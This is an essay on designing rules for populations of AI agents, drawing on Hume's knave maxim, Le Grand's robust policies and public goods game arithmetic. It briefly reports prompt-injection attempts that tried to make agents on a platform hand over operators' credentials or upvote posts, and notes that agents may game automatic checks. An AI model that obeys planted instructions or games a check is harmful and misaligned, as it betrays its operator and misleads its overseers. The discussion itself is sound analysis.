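# Knights and Knaves: Designing Institutions for Populations of AI Agents

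## What are knights, knaves and populations of AI agents?

An AI agent is a language-model system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. It might search a database, place an order, read the confirmation and choose its next step. Its operator is the person or organisation it acts for. When agents from many operators meet, in an online marketplace or on a shared pool of computing power, they have to divide resources and make deals, and somebody has to write the rules. The designer of those rules cannot see the agents' motives. Some agents may take account of the others, while some may pursue only their own ends. Writers on government and social policy have long faced the same problem with people. They call the first kind knights and the second knaves, and they have two competing maxims about which kind a designer should have in mind.

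How much a designer can see depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, starts from the case in which one organisation runs every agent, sets its goals and permissions, and can watch the whole system. Several organisations may instead bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet, which has no central authority. Once an agent deals with another organisation's agent, neither operator can inspect the other agent's design, settings or running state, and their records stay separate unless they have arranged to combine them. Their interests may also diverge, as when a buyer's agent and a seller's agent both gain from a sale but differ over the price.

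Some of this is already in use. Pactum's AI agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within fixed limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers. Large retailers run pricing software that responds to competitors' live prices many times a day. But among the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted, language-model agents designed to deal with one another were still rare in mid-2026. Apart from coding tools that split a job among several worker agents, the agents in these firms interacted mostly through shared documents, calendars and code. Much of the work on governing populations of AI agents therefore concerns arrangements that firms are only beginning to build.

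Building each agent carefully does not remove the problem. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents can each be faithful to their operators and still come into conflict, because the operators want different things. One of their examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This serves the user well but leaves the restaurants full for everyone else.

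### Knights, knaves and adversaries

A knave is an actor motivated only by its own interest. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume used the word in this sense when he wrote about constitutions. The British social-policy scholar Julian Le Grand later added the knight, an actor that acts to benefit others even at its own expense. Neither word has quite its everyday meaning. *Should Citizens of a Welfare State Be Transformed into "Queens"?* (2005), a review of one of Le Grand's later books, notes that his knaves are not necessarily involved in illegal activity. A knave responds to incentives, following or breaking a rule depending on which serves its interest, and it need not wish anyone harm.

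An adversary is an actor that may do anything, including harm that brings it no gain. This is a stronger assumption than knavery, because a designer who knows what a knave stands to gain can predict its behavior and influence it by changing the gain, but can do neither with an adversary.

A person's own interests are fairly easy to name, such as money, leisure and reputation. An AI agent has no money of its own, so its own interest has to mean the goal it pursues, which is usually the task its operator set or the operator's profit. An agent can therefore serve its operator devotedly and still be a knave among other agents, if it gives no weight to anyone else. Knight and knave can describe the choices an AI agent makes without implying that it has an inner life. Reid and colleagues use "plans" in the same way, to mean that an agent produces output that people would associate with planning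 if a human had produced it.

A shared computing budget shows the differences. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents with a fixed daily pool of credits for a paid online service. Each agent advances its own task by using the service freely and has no incentive to hold back, so the team uses up the credits well before the daily reset. Every task then stalls, including those of agents that used little. Suppose an agent on such a budget has to write a report. Ten credits are enough for a sound report, and thirty more would pay for extra checks that improve it slightly.

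If the agent is a knight, it stops at ten credits when other agents have work waiting, even though this makes its own report slightly worse. If it is a knave, it draws all forty, because the extra thirty are free. It doesn't mean to harm the other agents, and if the designer starts charging operators for each credit, and the extra thirty cost more than the extra checks are worth, it will also stop at ten. An adversary might send empty requests until the pool runs out, even with no report to write. The charge would not deter it, because it isn't seeking a gain that the charge could cancel, so the designer would have to cap its use or shut it out.

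Conduct does not always reveal which kind of actor is behind it. If credits cost enough, the knight and the knave both draw ten. Harm is an uncertain sign too. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant hidden or open instructions in posts that agents reading them might obey. Such instructions can direct an agent to hand over its operator's credentials, or just to upvote a post or follow an account. Upvotes are as useful to a knave with something to promote as they are to an adversary.

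### A public goods game

Game theory offers a general and exact way to describe the problem with the computing budget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. A player is rational in this sense if it chooses whatever best serves its preferences, which may be selfish or generous.

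In a public goods game, players decide how much of their own money to put into a common pot. Take four players with 10 tokens each. They choose at the same time, and each keeps whatever it does not contribute. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides the result equally among all four, including any who gave nothing. If player *i* contributes *c* tokens and the four contributions add up to *C*, player *i* ends with

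10 − *c* + (1.6 × *C*) / 4 = 10 − *c* + 0.4 × *C*.

Consider a single token. If its owner keeps it, it is worth 1. If the owner contributes it, the pot grows by 1.6 and the owner's quarter share of that is 0.4, so the owner has lost 0.6. The other three players have gained 0.4 each, or 1.2 together. Contributing a token thus makes the group richer by 0.6 and its owner poorer by 0.6. This holds for every token and does not depend on what anyone else does, as the payoffs for a player who contributes all or nothing show:

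| Other players who contribute all 10 tokens | Payoff from contributing 10 | Payoff from keeping 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |

In every row, a player who keeps the tokens ends with 6 more than one who contributes them, so a knave keeps them whatever it expects the others to do. If all four players are knaves, each ends with the 10 tokens it began with. If all four had contributed, the organiser would have turned the pot of 40 tokens into 64, and each player would have ended with 16. The four knaves therefore end with 24 fewer tokens than four contributors would, or 6 fewer each.

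This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each actor gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. The outcome in which nobody contributes is also a Nash equilibrium. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes such an outcome as one that is stable against a unilateral change by any user. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. Here, a player who alone switched to contributing would drop from 10 tokens to 4. Full contribution is not an equilibrium, because a player who alone switched to keeping would rise from 16 to 22.

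The exact numbers matter little as long as the multiplier is greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players, the condition given in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025). At 1, the pot does not grow, so there is nothing to gain by contributing. If four players had a multiplier of 5, each contributed token would return 1.25 to its owner, and a knave would contribute everything out of self-interest. Between those limits, self-interested players contribute nothing in equilibrium, even though the group does best when everyone contributes in full (*Corrupted by Reasoning*, 2025). Researchers who test AI agents vary the stakes inside this range. In the version in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), a contributed token returns 0.5 to its owner and 5 to the group. The group has far more to lose than in the four-player game, but a knave's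 best choice in a single round is still to contribute nothing.

What a knight does depends on its prosociality, the weight it gives to the welfare of others. Suppose a player values each token another player receives at *w* of its own. If it contributes a token, it loses 0.6 and the others gain 1.2, so it contributes when 1.2 × *w* is greater than 0.6, or when *w* is greater than one half. A knave has a *w* of zero. A player with a *w* of 0.3 cares somewhat about the others but still keeps every token, so in this game nobody could tell it from a knave. Players can be knights to different degrees, and whether a given degree affects a player's behavior depends on how much it gives up by cooperating.

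### What an institution changes

An institution is a set of rules, along with any monitoring and enforcement, that governs how actors deal with one another. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) applies the idea to populations of AI agents. It uses "institutional design" to mean designing and studying the rules that turn individual agents' actions into collective outcomes. The same agents can produce different outcomes under different rules.

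Suppose the organiser of the public goods game fines each player 0.7 tokens for every token it keeps. Contributing a token still costs the player 0.6 but now avoids a fine of 0.7, so the player is 0.1 better off than if it had kept the token. Four knaves will then contribute everything and end up with 16 tokens each, even though their motives haven't changed, and the organiser will never collect a fine. Somebody must be able to see what each player contributed and enforce the fine, and the cost of this comes out of the 24 tokens the group has gained.

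Players can also enforce rules on one another, though knaves can't be relied on to do so. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a game with the same multiplier and number of players, 20 tokens each, and ten rounds. After each round, players may spend tokens to punish others, and each token spent takes three from the target. A knave won't punish anyone in the last round, because it would spend tokens and get nothing back. An adversary might do so to cause damage, and might well target a generous player.

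Repeated interaction can partly substitute for fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise the folk theorems, which show that self-interested players can sustain cooperation when they interact repeatedly and care enough about future payoffs. If a player keeps its tokens in one round, the others may keep theirs in the next. This threat works only if players can recognise one another. An operator can copy an AI agent, replace it or run it under a new identity, and Törnberg argues that this weakens reputation and makes sanctions harder to enforce.

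The computing budget poses the same dilemma in reverse, since the agents take from a common pool while the players of the game contribute to one. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the problem in shared cloud infrastructure, where users who hoard scarce processor memory leave others waiting in a queue. A price on each credit serves the same purpose as the fine.

### Why AI agents might be either

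If AI agents were knights to begin with, a designer might need few fines. Their training gives some reason to hope they are. Developers first train a language model to predict text written mostly by people, who write a good deal about fairness, promises and taking turns. Developers then tune the model to give answers that human judges find helpful. A model trained this way may share where a textbook knave would not. But it has mostly been tuned to help its user, which is different from being considerate to a stranger's agent. Models can also learn bad tendencies from human text. Hammond and colleagues suggest editing training data to reduce vengefulness and the tendency to see every gain as someone else's loss.

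Other parts of the process make knavery more likely. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent skill of AI agents to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method in which a program checks whether the model has solved the task and training strengthens whatever led to success. The score doesn't count the credits left for other agents unless the developer includes them. An agent may also act like a knave because its operator never mentioned a shared resource and the agent overlooked it.

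Operators also have their own interests. Hammond and colleagues doubt that a designer can rely on changing agents' objectives when private, self-interested actors build the agents independently. Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation that sets its agents to spare a common resource soon loses out to competitors that do not, so operators could end up with knavish agents even if the underlying models tended towards knightly behaviour.

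The designer therefore has to write rules without knowing which kind of agent they will govern. Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, endorsed the maxim that whoever designs a government should suppose every man a knave and use his private interest to make him serve the public good. Le Grand (1997), in *Knights, Knaves or Pawns?*, held that since we do not know what motivates people, policies should work whether they are knights or knaves. Hume's maxim favors the fine in the public goods game, but Le Grand's also requires asking how the fine would affect players who were going to contribute anyway. Which maxim should guide the rules for AI agents depends on how the agents respond to such rules and on what is lost by applying them to agents who were knights all along.

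## Why did Hume want constitutions written as if every official were a knave?

Hume published *Of the Independency of Parliament* in 1741, during a quarrel over patronage. Ministers of the British Crown could give paid offices and honours to members of the House of Commons, and Robert Walpole, the chief minister, used them to keep the House on his side. The opposition, the country party, called this corruption. Eugene Miller, the editor of Hume's *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, reads the essay as criticising the opposition writer Bolingbroke and implicitly defending Walpole. Hume begins that defence with the maxim about knaves.

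Hume credits the maxim to earlier "political writers", and Alexander Hamilton later borrowed it from him. If a constitution does not make rulers' private interests serve the public, citizens have only their rulers' goodwill to protect them, which Hume counts as no security at all. A ruler with plenty of goodwill may be followed by one with none.

### True in politics, false in fact

In his second paragraph Hume concedes that it is "somewhat strange" for a maxim to be true in politics and false in fact. He accepts that many people are honest. He explains this by arguing that people are generally more honest in private dealings than in public business, and he gives three reasons.

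One reason is that honour restrains people less when they act in a body. *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?* (Farrant and Paganelli, 2005) explains this in economic terms. Someone who cheats a trading partner bears the whole loss of reputation, because the partner knows who did it. When a member of a party cheats, the blame falls on the party, and the cheat bears only a share of the loss. Suppose a dishonest act brings a gain of 10 and a loss of reputation worth 100. A person acting alone would end up worse off. In a party of 50 whose members share the blame equally, the person who commits the act loses only 2, so it becomes worth doing.

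A man who promotes his party's interest can also be sure of its approval, and he soon learns to despise what its opponents say. Hume adds that people will go to greater lengths for a party than for their private interest alone. Such a politician may therefore be quite unselfish towards his own side, but everyone else must still guard against him as if he were a knave. Much the same is true of an AI agent devoted only to its operator.

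Hume's remaining reason is majority voting. If self-interest moves most members of a senate, the whole senate acts as if nobody in it cared about the public, because the minority is outvoted. No member has to behave worse than before for this to happen. Voting exaggerates whichever motive is more common. Suppose each of 101 members has a 60 percent chance of being a knave. Knaves will then hold the majority about 98 percent of the time. If the chance is 40 percent, they will hold it only about 2 percent of the time, and the senate will usually act better than many of its members. Hume's conclusion depends on a remark in brackets, that self-interest will always influence the majority, and he gives no argument for it there.

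Hume's maxim applies to every man, but all three of his reasons concern people who act together. An official who decides alone and signs his own decisions still has his honour at stake, and nobody can outvote him, so the case for treating him as a knave is much weaker. The reasons also don't settle whether AI agents behave worse in groups, since the agents may have no sense of honour for a group to weaken.

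### Directing interest as well as checking it

In his third paragraph, Hume proposes judging any plan of government by the separate interest of each body that holds a share of power. If the division of power makes that interest agree with the public's, the government is "wise and happy". If nothing checks the interest or directs it to the public, the result will be faction, disorder and tyranny.

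An institution can check an interest by blocking what it would lead someone to do, for example by capping the credits that an AI agent may draw from a shared computing budget. It can also direct an interest by setting incentives so that the selfish choice is also the useful one, as the fine does in the public goods game.

The British constitution seems to Hume to fail this test. Only the Commons can grant money, and the Crown needs a great deal of it to govern. The king can refuse his assent to a law, but in practice this does little to restrain the Commons, and the Lords are too weak to hold out without the Crown's support. The Commons could therefore attach conditions to each grant and take the Crown's powers one after another. Hume thinks Cicero or Tacitus would have predicted that any body able to do this would do it, but the Commons had not.

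Hume answers that the members' individual interests restrain the House from pursuing its collective interest. The Crown has many offices to give, and a member who helps to strip it of power damages his own chances of receiving one. Farrant and Paganelli compare the members' position to a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of a social dilemma. The members would gain most collectively by uniting against the Crown, but each can do better by siding with it in return for a reward. Here the public benefits from the members' failure to cooperate. A designer of rules for AI agents could also want to prevent cooperation in a market where sellers' agents might otherwise agree to keep prices high.

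But offices are only part of Hume's answer. He writes that the Crown will always command enough votes to preserve the constitution "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house". Suppose the House has 100 members and the Crown secures 40 votes by giving out offices. If 20 of the other members vote to preserve the constitution because they think it right, the Crown wins with 60 votes. It would have only 40 and lose if those 20 were knaves with nothing to gain from the Crown. On this account, Hume's example of a constitution relies on some knights.

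This is hard to reconcile with Farrant and Paganelli's interpretation, in which Hume relies on knavery at every level and never on good character. They are more convincing about the constitution's origins. It grew out of centuries of bargaining between rival parties, not from a single plan, so in their view Hume didn't need to assume that a public-spirited author had drafted it.

Hume complains at the end of the essay that the country party should have asked how much influence the Crown ought to have over Parliament, instead of denying that it could have too little. He defends only the influence that comes from offices and honours, and calls private bribery infamous. He admits that nobody can fix the right amount of influence permanently, because the Crown's power lies with one person, and the same power may be too great under an able and ambitious king but too small under a weak one. The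 right amount is easier to settle in a republic, he says, because large assemblies can be presumed to be nearly equal in capacity and virtue.

That last presumption may not hold for a thousand copies of one AI model, because they would all share its faults. Agents built separately might balance one another in the way Hume describes.

### Brennan and Buchanan's defence

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defended the maxim again in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). In the chapter *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, they argue that political rules should be judged by how they would work among self-interested people, even if real officials are often better than that. Their argument does not depend on Hume's claim that people behave worse in public bodies.

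Brennan and Buchanan begin with someone who wants a house built. The owner asks about the reputations of several builders, chooses one who seems honest, and then hires a lawyer, who drafts the contract as if the builder were a rogue. The owner and the lawyer may both think fraud is unlikely, but the contract exists to deal with fraud if it happens, and it would be useless if they drafted it on the assumption that the builder was honest. Brennan and Buchanan say the same of Adam Smith's butcher, who supplies meat because it pays him to. He may also be kind, but a customer who wants to know whether the market will work without kindness has to ignore that.

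The comparison explains why a designer would assume knavery when drafting a rule. It does not show that the rule is worth having, since contracts cost money and some jobs go well with only an informal agreement. Brennan and Buchanan accept this, and also that strict rules can prevent good actions. For example, a constitutional amendment requiring the US government to balance its budget would restrain politicians who overspend for their own advantage, but it might also prevent a far-sighted government from steadying the economy in a recession.

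They argue that designers should nevertheless lean towards suspicion because harm rises faster than the degree of knavery. In their example, half of all monopolists charge the most profitable price, while the other half charge the lower price that competition would have produced. The average price is halfway between the two. With a straight-line demand curve, the loss to society grows with the square of the gap between the competitive output and the actual one. At the average price, the gap is half as large as under full monopoly, so the loss would be a quarter as large. But half of the monopolists cause the full loss and half cause none, so the true average is half the full loss. An economist who studied the average monopolist would underestimate the damage by a factor of two.

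The same arithmetic works for officials. Suppose that four officials have degrees of knavery of 0, 2, 2 and 8, and that each causes harm equal to the square of that number. The average degree is 3, and an official of degree 3 would cause harm of 9. The actual harms are 0, 4, 4 and 64, which average 18. In general, with squared losses,

average harm = (average knavery)² + variance of knavery,

where the variance measures how widely the officials differ. Here both terms equal 9. A designer who wanted one imaginary official to stand for all four would have to choose one with a degree of about 4.2, the square root of 18. This official is more knavish than the average but much less so than the worst.

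This argument depends on harm accelerating, so that each further selfish act does more damage than the last. Brennan and Buchanan derive this from ordinary assumptions about scarce goods and downward-sloping demand, but it does not hold everywhere. In the public goods game, the group loses 0.6 for every token a player keeps, whether it is the first or the tenth, so the average player gives the right estimate of the harm. Harm may accelerate with a shared computing budget, because overuse does little damage until the pool runs out and every task stalls. Harm can also slow down. If drawing half the credits is enough to stop all other work, drawing the rest adds little, and a designer who leans towards suspicion will overestimate the damage. Kogelmann (2015), in *Modeling the individual for constitutional choice*, argues that all the existing defences of the self-interest model fail, including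 the one based on accelerating harm.

### Worst case or expected loss?

Hume's maxim has two possible readings. On the worst-case reading, the designer chooses the rule under which the worst possible official does the least damage. On the expected-loss reading, the designer weighs each kind of official by how common it is and chooses the rule with the lowest average loss, including any loss the rule itself causes.

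Suppose the designer in the example above can adopt a strict rule that prevents any official from causing harm of more than 4. The rule also causes some loss for each official, because it adds paperwork and blocks some good decisions. The table gives the total loss per official without the rule, and with it for two different sizes of this added loss.

| Who the designer has in mind | No rule | Rule costing 10 | Rule costing 20 |
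|---|---|---|---|
| An official of average knavery | 9 | 14 | 24 |
| All four officials, averaged | 18 | 13 | 23 |
| The worst official | 64 | 14 | 24 |

A designer who considers only the average official rejects the rule whether it costs 10 or 20 per official. One who minimises expected loss accepts it at 10 and rejects it at 20. A worst-case designer accepts it at any cost below 60, regardless of how many officials are bad. If only one official in a thousand had a degree of 8 and the rest had 0, the average harm without the rule would be 0.064, but the worst-case designer's limit would still be 60 per official.

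Brennan and Buchanan's argument from accelerating harm supports the expected-loss reading. They assume that citizens are neutral about risk, and they conclude that the right model is "somewhat closer to the worst-case pole" than the average person is. Yet they also speak of protection against the worst outcomes. Farrant and Paganelli quote the book's preface, which describes constitutional norms as a possible "minimax strategy", one that minimizes the greatest possible loss. The argument from accelerating harm concerns average losses, so it does not establish that constitutions should follow such a strategy.

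Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, calls the worst-case reading "maximin constitutional design" and criticises it. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, he argues that designers should take the best precautions, which are seldom the greatest possible ones, because precautions carry risks of their own. His example comes from the American founding, when opponents of the new constitution wanted to forbid a standing army in peacetime because rulers might turn it against the people. Hamilton replied that a country without an army would invite invasion, and that an invader could destroy liberty as surely as a tyrant could.

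*A Fox in the Hedges*, a review of Vermeule's book, objects that some dangers threaten the constitutional system itself, and that a rule that leaves such a danger open is hard to call optimal. Expected loss can partly account for this. If the worst official in the example caused harm of 6,400 instead of 64, the average would rise to 1,602 and either kind of designer would adopt the rule. The case for the worst-case reading is stronger when a loss would be irreversible, or when the designer doesn't know how common bad officials are and so can't work out an average. Someone writing rules for AI agents that have never met before faces this second problem.

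Hume's maxim makes better sense as a deliberately pessimistic estimate of how people behave than as a plan for the worst case, because an adversary is worse than a knave. A designer who wanted protection against the worst case would have to assume adversaries and give up Hume's method of governing people through their interests.

Brennan and Buchanan also argue that knights themselves need protection from knaves. They describe a game in which defecting gains a player one dollar if the other player cooperates and twenty dollars if the other defects. A player who values the other's dollar at ten cents would gladly cooperate with someone who cooperates. But it will defect to protect itself unless it expects about 90 percent of the people it meets to cooperate. A population of mostly such mild knights can therefore behave like knaves, and a rule that restrains the few real knaves lets the rest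 cooperate as they would have liked to.

They add that positions of power attract those who want to use them, just as the highest bidder for a monopoly is likely to be the firm that means to exploit it most. But Vermeule notes that public-spirited people may avoid jobs that put them under constant suspicion. He also reports the objection that rules written for knaves can weaken the public spirit of those already in office, a form of crowding out.

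### When would the maxim work for AI agents?

A designer who follows Hume has to know what the knave wants. Hume could take it for granted that members of Parliament wanted offices, honours and money. With an AI agent, the designer can start by assuming that it pursues its assigned task or its operator's profit, since many operators are firms. But one operator cannot inspect another's agent, and the agent may have tendencies that neither its developer nor its operator intended. An agent trained to pass an automatic check may aim to pass the check rather than do the good work its operator wanted. A rule that rewards the operator's profit would then appeal to an interest the agent doesn't have.

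The designer must also control something the knave wants. The Crown could grant or withhold offices. Whoever runs a marketplace for AI agents can similarly withhold access, charge for credits or publish records of past conduct. But a charge falls on the agent's operator, and it changes the agent's behavior only if the agent considers the cost or the operator intervenes. A ban is weak if the operator can bring the agent back under a new name. Experiments are needed to test whether penalties change how AI agents behave at all.

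It also matters who holds control. Farrant and Paganelli point out that Brennan and Buchanan compare constitutional rules to railings and fences, which work whatever anyone wants. But people have to enforce rules, and those people may be knaves too. Hume's example partly avoids this problem, since the Crown had its own reasons for using its offices to protect its position. A company that runs a marketplace also has its own interests. If it earns a fee on every sale, it may be slow to exclude an agent that cheats but sells a lot. The designer would have to ask Hume's question about the company before relying on it to govern the agents.

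Finally, the maxim is worth following only if little is lost when the officials turn out to be knights. Farrant and Paganelli note that a rule that never binds a good official is merely unnecessary, while one that does will reduce efficiency somewhat. They repeat Buchanan's story that the economist Richard Musgrave, who thought much better of governments than Buchanan did, said he wouldn't muzzle a pet tiger in case it bit somebody, because he might want it to eat the grass.

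For AI agents, the loss depends heavily on the kind of rule. In the computing budget, a knight whose report needs ten credits will use ten whether or not credits have a price. If its next report needs forty, it can still buy them if its operator can afford to. A fixed cap of ten credits would stop the knave's waste equally well, but it would also ruin the knight's second report. Monitoring uses time and computing power in either case. These losses arise even if the knight's motives never change. If being treated as a knave also makes an agent less willing to cooperate, the designer has to count that as a further loss.

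## What did Le Grand mean by a policy that works for knights and knaves alike?

Le Grand worried that rules written for knaves, as Hume's maxim recommends, might spoil the knights. He explained this concern in a July 1995 lecture at the London School of Economics, which became *Knights, Knaves or Pawns?*. Britain was then changing how it ran its hospitals, schools and social security, and Le Grand thought the changes reflected a new belief about what motivates people. He found that neither the new belief nor the old one rested on evidence.

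### A welfare state for knights and pawns

Le Grand attributes the outlook of Britain's post-war welfare state mainly to democratic socialists such as Richard Titmuss, a scholar of social policy. They expected doctors, teachers and officials to work for the public good, and better-off taxpayers to pay willingly for poorer people. They expected much less of the people who used the services. Patients had to wait their turn and parents had to trust the teachers. The Labour politician Anthony Crosland complained in 1971 that councils even decided what colour to paint their tenants' doors. In Le Grand's terms, knights paid for the welfare state and ran it for the benefit of pawns, people who accept what the state gives them and do not respond to incentives.

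This view lost support over the following decades. Researchers, including Le Grand himself, found that the middle classes benefited from key services at least as much as the poor did. Economists began to explain officials' conduct as self-interest, and taxpayers resisted paying for more redistribution. By the 1990s, reformers were designing policies as if staff, taxpayers and users were all knaves.

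Some of these policies directed self-interest and others restrained it, much as Hume had proposed. In a quasi-market, the state still pays for a service, but independent providers compete to supply it. A school that neglects its pupils loses them to other schools, along with the state funding for each pupil, so even a selfish head teacher has a reason to run it well. Other policies, which Le Grand calls legal welfare, rely on compulsion. A minimum wage forces employers to pay more, and the Child Support Agency forced absent fathers to help pay for their children.

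Le Grand admits that his picture is stylised and partly assertion. Social security never fitted it well, because officials had always worried about people who avoided work. Welshman (2007) goes further in *Knights, Knaves, Pawns, and Queens*. He examines the British debate of the 1970s over "transmitted deprivation", the theory that poor parents pass their poverty on to their children, and concludes that concern with how people behaved went well beyond benefit fraud. He also finds the word "pawns" inadequate for attitudes towards the poor at the time, and disputes Le Grand's dating of the changes. These objections weaken Le Grand's history more than the proposal he built on it, because his case for robust policy depends on designers not knowing what motivates people, and not on what earlier policymakers believed.

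### The hospital

A designer who doesn't know people's motives may think it safest to assume that they are knaves, because trusting knaves could be disastrous, while rules for knaves should do little harm to knights. To illustrate the danger of trusting knaves, Le Grand describes a hospital that pays its doctors fixed salaries and never reviews their work. Most are knights who do their best for patients, often at some personal sacrifice. A few senior doctors are knaves. They spend their time on the golf course or managing their investments, and the damage they do threatens the hospital's survival.

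The hospital then introduces performance-related pay. The knaves now earn more by treating their patients properly, so they do. The knights were never working for the money, so they carry on as before. Everyone is working well, and the hospital survives.

Le Grand doubts that the knights would carry on as before. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, he imagines a devoted doctor whose pay rises sharply under the new scheme. She may wonder whether she had been accepting too little pay or working too hard, and this may lead her to start looking after her own interests. Titmuss had made a similar argument about paying people to give blood.

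A defender of performance pay could reply that this doesn't matter, because incentives that are right for knaves are also right for former knights, and patients get the same treatment as before. Le Grand answers that it is distasteful to set up a system that turns knights into knaves, since most people think it morally better to act for others than for oneself. He also points out that the reply works only if nobody can profit from the scheme at the public's expense. Doctors who can make their performance look better than it is will collect the bonus without doing all the work.

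An invented example shows how these objections depend on each other. Suppose the hospital has 17 knights and 3 knaves as doctors. A doctor who works properly treats ten patients a day, and an idle one treats four. On fixed salaries only the knaves idle, so the hospital treats 170 + 12 = 182 patients a day. A bonus scheme that doctors can't game raises this to 200 and keeps it there however many knights become knaves.

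Now suppose that doctors can pad their records, so that a knave treats eight patients and claims the bonus for ten. The hospital treats 170 + 24 = 194 patients if all the knights remain knights, but it loses two more for each one who becomes a knave. If *k* knights change, the total is

194 − 2 × *k*.

With six converts, the hospital is back to treating 182 patients a day, and it is also paying for the bonuses. If it then dropped the scheme and the converts remained knaves, it would treat only 146 a day, with 11 knights treating ten each and 9 knaves treating four each.

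The leaky bonus scheme compares better with fixed salaries when knaves are common. A hospital with ten knights and ten knaves treats 140 patients a day on fixed salaries, but would treat 160 under the bonus scheme even if every knight became a knave. Performance pay is therefore a poor choice where most people were already working well and the scheme is easy to cheat, but a much better one where few people were working well.

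Le Grand's objection about distaste doesn't depend on these totals, and would apply even to a scheme with no loopholes that treated 200 patients a day. It is less clear whether the objection applies to AI agents, because it rests on the moral worth of a person's motives, and "knight" and "knave" may describe only how an AI agent chooses.

Another strategy is to keep trusting people while trying to make them more trustworthy. Le Grand associates this with the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who wanted to re-educate citizens in their responsibilities, but finds him vague about how to do it. Laws might help, since a father who is required to support his children may come to share the disapproval the law expresses and later pay without being forced. With AI agents, a developer can try to change a model's tendencies directly by retraining it, but a marketplace operator can't retrain the agents that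 other firms bring to it.

### Grants, surpluses and matching payments

Le Grand prefers what he calls robust strategies, which should succeed whatever motives people have. He gives four examples to show that such strategies are possible, two from the National Health Service of the time and two of his own proposals. The political theorist Robert Goodin uses "robust" differently, for institutions that can adapt to new situations.

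Two NHS schemes subsidised the premises of general practitioners (family doctors). Under the cost rent scheme, a doctor who bought new premises received a yearly payment roughly equal to the interest on a mortgage for the whole price, regardless of how the doctor had paid. Improvement grants covered up to two-thirds of the cost of improving premises, but only for doctors who owned them. A knight would use the schemes to give patients a better building, while a knave would use them to own a more valuable one.

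Suppose a new treatment room costs £30,000 and the grant pays £20,000, so the doctor pays the other £10,000. If the room adds £15,000 to the value of the property, a knave gains £5,000 by building it. If it adds only £6,000, a knave would lose £4,000 and won't build it, but a knight who thinks the benefit to patients is worth the loss still will. The policy works for both only when the doctor's private gain covers the private cost.

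Le Grand considers the schemes very successful and says this is no coincidence. He cites a 1992 survey by Hambros Bank, which found yearly spending of £6,500 per doctor through the two schemes. He gives £620 as the comparable figure for doctors' suites in health centres. The first figure is more than ten times the second, but it included help with buying new premises, while the £620 went on maintaining and refurbishing existing suites. Buying a building costs more than maintaining it, so part of the gap would exist whatever motivated the owners.

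Even a like-for-like comparison would leave other explanations open. The schemes offered doctors a large subsidy, which tends to raise spending by itself. Doctors who chose to own their premises may also have already cared more about them. And spending would be high even if every doctor were a knave, so high spending cannot show that the schemes also appealed to knights. A better test would offer two groups of similar doctors equal subsidies for the same kind of work, but let only one group keep the increase in the property's value. It would measure both how much the doctors spent and how much patients benefited.

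Le Grand's other NHS example is fund-holding, under which some family doctors held a budget for buying services for their patients. They could keep any surplus if they spent it on something that benefited patients. A doctor might hire another member of staff, which would improve the service and make the doctor's own day easier, so both motives again favour the same act. But a doctor can also create a surplus by buying less treatment than patients need, and the rule about how to spend it doesn't prevent that.

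Le Grand thinks that the way the state funded long-term care encouraged knavery. It helped people with the cost only after they had run down their savings to a set level, which penalised those who had saved and gave families a reason to hide or give away what they owned. Making relatives legally responsible for the cost would tempt them to do the same. Le Grand proposes that the state instead pay for a basic level of care for everyone who needs it, and match each further pound that recipients or their relatives contribute, up to a limit.

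Suppose the basic level of care is worth £200 a week and the state will match contributions of up to £100. A family that adds nothing gets care worth £200, while one that adds £100 gets care worth £400. Because each pound contributed buys two pounds' worth of care, both someone who cares only about their own comfort and a relative who wants to help have a reason to contribute. Neither has to reveal their savings. Le Grand concedes that the state gives more to those who can contribute more. In this example, it spends £300 on the family with money to spare and £200 on the one without.

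He proposes the same arrangement for pensions, where he thinks the drawback is smaller. Britain already subsidised private pensions through tax relief, which cost about half as much as the state pension and favoured people who paid higher rates of tax. Matching grants could use the same money and would also reach people who paid no tax.

### A test with three conditions

Le Grand doesn't give a formal test for a robust policy, but his objections to performance pay supply one. A policy is robust if it meets three conditions:

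- A knave gains by doing what the designer wants.
- A knight remains as willing to do it as before.
- Any loopholes that remain do little harm.

The table compares his strategies, using performance pay as the example of a strategy for knaves and the premises grants as the example of a robust one.

| Strategy | With a knave | With a knight | Harm from loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| For knights: fixed salary, no review | Does little work | Works well | Large, since nothing prevents idleness |
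| For knaves: performance pay | Works for the bonus | Works well, but may become a knave | Depends on how easily doctors can pad their records |
| Robust: grants for doctors' own premises | Improves the building to raise its value | Improves the building for the patients | Some money goes on work that helps the owner more than the patients |

Hume's maxim requires only the first condition, that a knave should gain by doing the desired act. A rule can meet this condition and still make knights less willing to do the act. Le Grand notes that Bernard Mandeville used the word "knave" in this way before Hume, describing the ideal constitution as one "which remains unshaken though most men should prove knaves".

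The condition about willingness matters most when the condition about loopholes is hard to meet. A follower of Hume might say that closing loopholes is part of making a rule knave-proof, and a perfect rule would have none. Designers usually can't write a perfect rule, though, and the remaining loopholes do less harm if there are still knights who won't use them. In the hospital whose bonuses have loopholes, each remaining knight adds two patients a day.

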